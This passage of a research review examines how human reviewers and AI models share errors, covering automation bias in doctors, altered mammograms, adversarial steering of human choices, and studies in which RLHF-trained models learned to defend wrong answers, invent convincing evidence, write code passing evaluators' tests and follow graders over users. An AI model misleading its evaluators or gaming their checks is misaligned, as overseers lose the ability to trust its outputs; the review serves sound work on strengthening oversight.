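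People were still better second checkers than another model. On the test items, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. At least one of Sonnet and a human committee was right on 79.1% of these items, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini. People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

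Some of this came from a difference in caution. On one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People also needlessly refused safe instructions more often than Sonnet did. Cautious reviewers therefore suit an organisation that worries more about dangerous actions than about delays.

Reaching 78.0% would require someone to know which of the two judges to believe each time. When exactly one was right, it was Sonnet 55% of the time, so always siding with Sonnet would still be wrong in 45% of these cases. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, using several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below using the better judge throughout.

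### What help from a model did to the raters

Other raters answered the same items with help from a model. In one version, Sonnet suggested up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The raters saw the candidates in random order and did not see which one Sonnet preferred. In the other version, Gemini split the item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

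The first kind of help lowered the committees' overall accuracy from 62.5% to 61.7%, and the second raised it to 64.5%. These overall changes were small because two large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

| | Candidate answers (compared with Sonnet) | Smaller questions (compared with Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right when the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
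| Committee right when the model was right | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
| Both wrong, as a share of all items | 22% → 28% | 23% → 29% |

With either kind of help, people agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. The coincident-failure ratio rose from 1.7 to about 2.1 with the candidate answers and 2.2 with the smaller questions. People corrected far fewer of the model's errors, but their overall accuracy barely changed or improved slightly, so an organisation that tracked only its reviewers' accuracy would not have noticed the drop in corrections.

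These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed. But a less able group should have done worse both where the model was right and where it was wrong. The raters who had help did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they were following it.

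A less obvious weakness is that the researchers judged whether a model was wrong by the answers it gave on its own, not by the advice on the rater's screen. On two of the datasets, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants couldn't, so some raters received bad advice on questions the model was counted as getting right. This probably explains much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on the web-search questions when people saw Sonnet's candidates.

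Giving raters alternatives did little to protect them from Sonnet's errors. When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% on the task about preferred replies. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't simply accepting its first choice. They may have found the wrong answer plausible for the same reasons Sonnet ranked it first, or Sonnet's argument for it may have been more persuasive.

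Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions that the cultural questions were split into, so most raters were checking its answers rather than supplying their own.

People sometimes followed the advice even when they had doubts. One item described a trading agent that bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to a manager. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive. Three people working alone all gave that answer, two with 75% confidence and one with 50%. Three others saw Sonnet's candidates and all called the report deceptive, with confidence of only 50%, 25% and 50%.

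The most worrying change for safety was on dangerous robot tasks described in detail. People working alone judged 89.7% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the two groups that had help. Developers also use human ratings to train models, so errors that raters pick up from one model can be passed on to the next.

### Altered mammograms

None of those items came from an attacker. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested a network and five breast-imaging specialists on X-rays altered to change the diagnosis. The researchers trained one image generator to insert signs of cancer into healthy scans and another to remove them from scans of patients with cancer. The network correctly classified 363 of the original test scans but gave the opposite diagnosis on 251 of them (69.1%) after they were altered. Removing signs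 of cancer changed its diagnosis on 42 of 44 scans, and inserting them changed it on 209 of 319.

The specialists had a different task. They looked at 436 scans, half of them altered, and judged each one real or fake, or said they couldn't tell.

| Reader's experience | Altered scans spotted | Real scans recognised | Average time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 8 seconds |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 14 seconds |
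| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 8 seconds |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 7 seconds |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 19 seconds |

The two columns of percentages have to be read together, because a reader who called every scan fake would spot all the altered ones. The least experienced reader spotted 44% of the fakes but also failed to recognise 39% of the real scans as real, a combined result barely better than guessing. Only the reader with seven years' experience did well on both measures.

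The researchers then showed the specialists 100 real scans beside their altered versions, with an image of the differences, before testing them on new scans. Two specialists spotted many more fakes (up from 51% to 65% and from 35% to 51%), but one of the two also rejected more real scans. Overall accuracy rose for one specialist, stayed the same for another and fell for the other three. Zhou and colleagues still consider training promising, and suggest that catching more attacks is worth a few false alarms.

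Nobody asked the specialists for a diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how often they would have made the same error as the network. They probably often would have, because the alterations changed the tissue that a radiologist examines rather than adding faint noise. Given one altered scan that appeared to show cancer and one that didn't, the network ranked them correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for real scans. If the visible signs of a tumour are gone, a radiologist who believes the scan is genuine may well agree that there is no cancer. As with the bananas altered to look like a crocodile, the answer would fit the altered image but not the original.

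Radiologists in a hospital would have some protection that the experiment left out. They can usually consult earlier scans and the patient's history, and they work from images with more detail than the reduced versions used in the experiment.

### Cancers that both tend to miss

People and networks also find some genuine mammograms hard to read. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers from Australia's screening programme, in which two radiologists read every scan independently. In each case, radiologists had passed an earlier scan as normal. Specialists who reviewed the earlier scans judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have been acted on. The researchers called these "missed" cancers.

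They tested two networks, GMIC and GLAM, after further training on Australian scans. GMIC detected 83% of the cancers that two radiologists had missed and 90% of the others, and GLAM detected 80% and 87%. Both networks therefore failed about 1.6 times as often on the cancers that the radiologists had missed. The networks also did worse when two specialists disagreed about where a tumour was. GMIC found 95.5% of the tumours that the specialists located in almost exactly the same place, and 90.8% of those on which they agreed least.

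Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding a network to the two radiologists might catch more than 80% of the cancers they now miss. That estimate is doubtful because the networks were probably tested on the later scans, on which the cancers had already been diagnosed. The comparison group includes cancers that specialists couldn't see on the earlier scans even in hindsight, yet GMIC detected nearly 90% of them. The results are good evidence that some cases are hard for both people and networks, but not that a network would have found the missed cancers in time.

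### Measuring the overlap before buying a tool

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that each hospital measure the overlap between its doctors' errors and a language model's before adopting the model, because the overlap may differ from that in a published study with other doctors and patients. Doctors record a diagnosis and plan before seeing any of the model's output, and the model then receives the same information. Assessors compare both answers with a reference standard set in advance and sort the cases into the four groups used above for Sonnet and the committees. The hospital then repeats the exercise with doctors using the model, because a model that could have corrected their errors may not do so once they rely on it.

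In a worked example of 1,000 cases, only the doctors err on 8.0%, only the model errs on 6.0%, and both err on 1.5%. The doctors' total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would err on 0.71% of cases. The observed overlap is 2.1 times as large. The proposal is to reject a tool if this ratio exceeds a limit fixed beforehand, such as 1.2, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm.

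The proposed test needs many cases. With these error rates, a doctor and a model that err independently would share only about seven errors in 1,000 cases, and chance alone can easily double or halve that number. They would pass the test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000 cases. Few hospitals could have experts establish the right answer for so many patients, and they would have to repeat the audit after every major update to the model.

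A looser limit would require fewer cases, but would also allow tools whose errors overlap more with the doctors'. Smaller audits could still detect a very large overlap, or identify a type of patient about whom the doctors and the model tend to be wrong together. As far as the proposal's authors know, nobody has yet published these four figures for a hospital's own cases.

### When the advice is wrong

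The audit's second stage is meant to detect automation bias, which has a larger effect in experiments than most of the perceptual biases described earlier. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group sound recommendations for all six cases and inserted errors into three of the six for the other group.

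The doctors given sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% among those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 points. These averages appear to include three cases in which both groups received sound advice, so the gap was probably about twice as wide on the three cases where the advice differed. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

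The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. Even a doctor who ignored a bad recommendation would have scored below one who followed a good recommendation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with mammograms that has the same limitation but found an even larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 scans looked. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

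| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers prepared the suggestions instead of using a real AI product, and a tool used in hospitals might make fewer or different errors. If it made fewer, each error would affect the average result less, but radiologists might also be less prepared for it.

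The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the level people reached unaided. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that adding explanations does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. The finding about explanations fits the experience of Shi and colleagues, whose raters saw a reason beside every candidate answer.

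People don't seem to notice when a model misleads them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI aid suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the aid than without it, though the difference was borderline significant, and their confidence did not depend on whether the aid was right. Reviewers who escalate only the cases they feel unsure about would therefore miss many of these errors.

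### Judging before or after seeing the model's answer

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first worked with ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

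Doctors who saw the AI before making their own judgement scored 85% on average. Those who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI. The 3-point difference in final scores was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 8 points against it. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

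This doesn't show that judging first makes doctors worse at catching errors, because the AI was usually right. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so following it more closely would have tended to raise their scores. A safety check depends on what doctors do when the AI is wrong, and the main results don't separate those cases. A better test would combine the two designs by planting errors, as the Pakistani trial did, and varying when doctors see the AI's answers.

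Doctors who committed to an answer first were still willing to change it. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. It is encouraging that so few scores fell, but the AI also had fewer chances to mislead the doctors.

In the trial, the doctors' answers also influenced the AI. Doctors in the group that judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering them, but it didn't reliably do so. In a later analysis of 58 cases, which *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites, the AI's list included every diagnosis the doctor had given in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor who took that agreement as confirmation would often have been seeing their own answer repeated. To get two independent opinions,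 a hospital has to keep the doctor's and the AI's answers separate until both are recorded.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends that doctors judge first or in parallel, and that any disagreement go to a second doctor who has seen neither answer. Even if judging first doesn't improve the final decision, it leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the model's answer. The hospital can use that record to measure how much the doctors' errors overlap with the model's, and to notice if doctors start changing correct answers to match the model.

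### Does more time help?

Reviewers at work often have to hurry. None of these experiments gave otherwise identical groups different time limits, so they offer only indirect evidence about how many more errors reviewers would catch with more time.

Shi and colleagues compared completion times with and without help, and found that large increases in time often brought no gain in accuracy. On one item, three people working alone all answered correctly in 27 to 80 seconds, while three others who worked through Gemini's smaller questions took 57 to 347 seconds and all answered incorrectly. They spent much of the extra time reading answers that Gemini had filled in, all of which supported the same conclusion.

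In the mammogram study, the reader who was best at spotting fakes averaged about 7 seconds per scan, and the least accurate reader averaged 19. People slow down when they are unsure, and five readers are too few to separate the effect of time from that of skill, so we can't conclude that speed improved anyone's judgement.

AI help doesn't clearly free up time for checking either. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies that measured time and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with a plausible range from about 4 minutes saved to 5 minutes lost. It also found that doctors using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

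Time pressure could still do serious harm. Shi and colleagues cite older research on automation that found people under heavy workloads monitor a machine less carefully, especially one they trust. Extra time probably helps most when a reviewer can use it to check evidence the model didn't supply, such as an earlier scan or a web search. Using it to study the model's own reasoning may only make a wrong answer more familiar.

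### Do models' shared errors pass to people?

In the cases so far, people made the model's errors while it was advising them. If many people consult similar models, the errors might also spread into judgements that people think of as their own. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this among users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections and scientific advances.

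Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so asking a second or third model added little. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters.

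To see whether people had picked up these errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts, but it might have done so simply because both were moving toward the truth. To separate the two explanations, Spiro fitted this equation:

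change in crowd's forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

Here β₁ measures movement toward what eventually happened, and β₂ measures any additional movement toward the models. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, so when the models were 10 points above the crowd, the crowd rose by an extra 0.2 points. The effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

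This is weak evidence that the errors don't spread. If the true effect had been as large as the estimate, the study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The second forecast also came only a few months after ChatGPT's launch, before any of the three models whose errors Spiro measured had been released. And Metaculus users were unlikely to copy a model, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three. Errors could influence the doctors and radiologists in the automation bias experiments much more directly, because they had an answer in front of them when they decided.

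Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Across five subject areas, the human pattern resembled the models' before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87) but not afterwards (−0.28), whereas copying the models would have made the patterns more alike. Neither figure is reliable, because each comparison has only five points and the later period has only 60 questions. But the early resemblance can't be due to people consulting ChatGPT, and Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training text.

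If that is right, people and models can share errors even when neither has seen the other's answers. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the coincident-failure ratio was about 1.7 for people who had no help and 2.1 or 2.2 for those who did. Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has decided may prevent that increase, but it can't remove the overlap that exists without help.

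## What happens when a system is optimised against human judgement?

Systems optimised against human judgement can mislead people far more than the faint perturbations in the transfer experiments did. Researchers computed those perturbations to change a network's answer, so the results don't show how people would fare against a search for inputs that mislead them. Such a search can use a model fitted to human choices, or train a system on what people approve of, so it doesn't need a gradient through a brain. Researchers have tried both methods, though the best-known experiment on approval had flaws that probably inflated its result.

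### Attacking a model of human choice

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used records of people playing simple games to train a small network to predict each player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then trained a second system, the adversary, by trial and error to steer that network. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

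In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and learned after each choice whether it had earned a reward. An adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, but it could decide when. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The network that imitated people chose the target 76.4% of the time, so most of the effect carried over to the participants.

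The adversary tended to place the target's rewards where players would find them and the other square's rewards where players would miss them. Preferring the target was a reasonable response to this selected evidence, so the players' reasoning may have been sound.

This experiment also shows that an attack trained against one system can be much less effective against another. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. It made Q-learning choose the target 73.4% of the time, but made the network that imitated people choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human data made Q-learning choose the target 55.2% of the time. Someone who had tested only the Q-learning attack would have greatly underestimated how far human choices can be steered.

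The effect was smaller in a game where players had to press a key for most shapes but hold back for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no access to the players' responses. The 139 players who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In a third game, players decided how much money to entrust to a partner, who received three times that amount and chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings took the partner's role with 209 people and earned significantly more than a partner who chose at random. It repaid generously at first, then returned less. With 155 other people, an adversary trained to make earnings equal narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings, so the method can also serve a cooperative goal.

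These games are much simpler than reviewing a scan or a program, and some people are harder to steer than others. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, classed 36% of people as resistant to adversarial reward schedules and found that behaviour beforehand partly predicted susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60). The paper proposes fitting a small model to each user's choices and flagging patterns outside the natural range.

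### Training on what people approve

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has the same role as the model that imitated human players in Dezfouli and colleagues' work.

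*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF raises approval more than correctness. In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Evaluators weren't told whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

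The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one built from general preferences between chatbot answers and one from judgements of this task. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
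|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift toward harder questions can't explain the increase. Evaluators weren't trying less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

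After training, the reading model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. A detector had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The flawed reward was therefore the cause, not reinforcement learning itself.

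*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) argues that the reward was much more flawed than it would be in ordinary training. The software had cut the reading passages so short that the model lacked enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never received the passage. Since neither model had the information to identify the right answer, training could reward little except sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, their models chose the same answer letter for about 98% of questions.

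They then supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The full passages made the largest difference. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

This failed replication covers only one of the three setups. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. The programming setup also cut off some problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

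Wen and colleagues replied in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They point out that such shortening is common in popular training software, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long articles either. This fairly describes some human review, but their 2024 paper presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning these restrictions. Its figures are good evidence of what can happen when whoever supplies the reward can't check the answer, but poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

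*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language can rise together. RLHF increased the share of responses that received an evaluator's top rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but made empty rhetoric and evasive wording more common.

### How approval selects the errors that reviewers miss

A model doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone for its errors to collect in a reviewer's blind spots. Suppose it starts with 60% correct answers, 30% obvious errors and 10% subtle ones. The reviewer approves 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones. Each round of training then changes how common each kind of answer is:

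new share = old share × approval rate for that kind / average approval rate

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 83% | 88% |
| Obvious errors | 30% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Subtle errors | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Share of errors the reviewer misses | 27.5% | 61% | 77% |
| Uncaught errors, as a share of all answers | 11.0% | 10.3% | 9.3% |

Training has cut the model's error rate from 40% to 12%, but the reviewer now misses 77% of the errors instead of 27.5%. As a result, the share of answers with an uncaught error has fallen only from 11% to about 9%. The reviewer is no worse than before, and would still miss only 27.5% of an untrained model's errors. On this model's errors, the coincident-failure ratio has therefore risen from 1 to 2.8, even though the model and the reviewer began with unrelated weaknesses.

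This example is more favourable than the results of Wen and colleagues, because the reviewer still prefers correct answers to subtle errors. If the reviewer preferred subtle errors, those errors would gradually replace correct answers.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general form of this rule, which biologists know as the Price equation:

change in the average level of a trait = Cov(w, s)

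Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. A trait spreads if the answers that show it have a higher w than the average answer. In the example, subtle errors spread in the first round because the reviewer approved 80% of them and only 65% of all answers. In the second round, average approval had risen to 85%, so subtle errors became slightly less common.

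Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a similar result for models that agree with a user's false beliefs. They used publicly available reward models to score responses that agreed with the user and responses that corrected the user. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Selection for approval can therefore make a model either more or less truthful, depending on what the reward favours. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward when a response agrees with a false belief, but this requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training.

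Even a checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer can end up selecting many of them. Let c be the chance that an answer is correct and f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker accepts every correct answer, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − c) × f / (c + (1 − c) × f)

With f at 5%, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong on problems that the model solves half the time, compared with 49% on problems that it solves only 5% of the time. The checker is equally good in both cases, but many more of the answers it checks are wrong on the hard problems.

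*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in mathematics. Human experts re-examined solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. They rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that had needed two attempts, and 49% of those to problems that had needed five to eight. Two language models given the same task rejected only 24% and 13% of the solutions to the hardest problems, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated how often the checker was wrong.

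A model may also learn to follow its grader directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. When the grader's apparent preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, later versions followed the grader's more. If the grader is a person, such a model might adapt to what it predicts that person will accept, even on tasks that were not in its training.

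### Pictures that sway both models and people

Vision–language models increasingly make choices for people, such as which hotel to book. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of hotels, houses, products and job candidates to make nine such models choose them. An image generator changed features such as lighting and background while keeping the main subject recognisable. Another AI model judged the results and suggested improvements over many rounds. The researchers then showed pairs of pictures to 154 people.

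The table gives the chance that people chose a picture from a pair, for each of three ways of optimising the edits. The middle column gives the result for a single edit meant only to make the picture more appealing.

| Optimisation method | Original picture | Single edit | Optimised picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 30% | 62% | 62% |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | 30% | 56% | 68% |
| CVPO | 29% | 59% | 66% |

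A single edit raised people's choices by 26 to 32 points, within the 20-to-40-point range that the researchers report for the models. Faint adversarial perturbations, by contrast, had affected networks at least ten times as strongly as people.

But most of the effect on people came from that single edit. Further optimisation against a model added a statistically significant gain with only one of the three methods. In a comparison of the final pictures from all three methods, Gemini 3 Flash chose CVPO's 76% of the time and VisualTextGrad's 14%, while people chose them 52% and 51% of the time. The study was too small to detect slight preferences, but large enough to detect a difference the size of Gemini's. Apparently, people and models both prefer attractive pictures, but much of what the optimiser found beyond that influenced only the models.

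This differs from a shared perceptual weakness. Someone who prefers a hotel room with warm lighting and better furniture has perceived the picture correctly, and so has the model. The choice has no right answer, and it may be sensible, since Cherep and colleagues allowed edits to add minor amenities that would make a real room more useful. If the edited picture misrepresents the hotel, the person and the model have both relied on false evidence, and perceiving the picture more accurately wouldn't help.

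A person who checks a model's choice may approve it for the same superficial reasons that led the model to make it. Cherep and colleagues tried to prevent this by using an image generator to even out lighting, background and similar features before models and people compared the pictures. Three rounds of this weakened the preference for optimised pictures in both models and people, but didn't eliminate it in the models.

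### What makes reviewers harder to mislead

Independent ground truth is the best-supported remedy. Rewarding correctness made the reading model of Wen and colleagues both more accurate and less misleading, and access to the passages had a similar effect on accuracy in the rerun. The remedy works less well if a shortcut also leads to correct answers during training. Soubki and colleagues rewarded a small language model only for correct answers to arithmetic questions, but included hints from a user. When at least half the hints in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests.

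Developers can't always tell whether an answer is correct. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead labels training examples by how strict the evaluator was, then gives the model a strict label during testing. In one experiment, this reduced wrongful agreement from 47.9% to 21.6% and raised accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. But the results were unreliable, and three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

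Better-informed evaluators may also resist persuasion, but it matters what information they get. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. The published accuracy figures imply these approval rates:

| What people saw with the problem | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
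|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% |

An argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, right or wrong, while arguments on both sides helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Each condition had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily explain the fall from 53% to 47%. We also don't know whether arguments on both sides would still help if a developer trained the model to make both persuasive.

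The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues might have done better with more time. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but evaluators had only three minutes. The programming evaluators used more than nine of their ten minutes. People with no time limit wrote the correct answers to the reading questions, so careful readers could evidently find them. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so they can't say how many of the trained model's errors a slower reader would have caught.

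The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit either, but Chandna and colleagues say they did not have access to the whole story. The model trained on that reward still made its wrong answers much more convincing.
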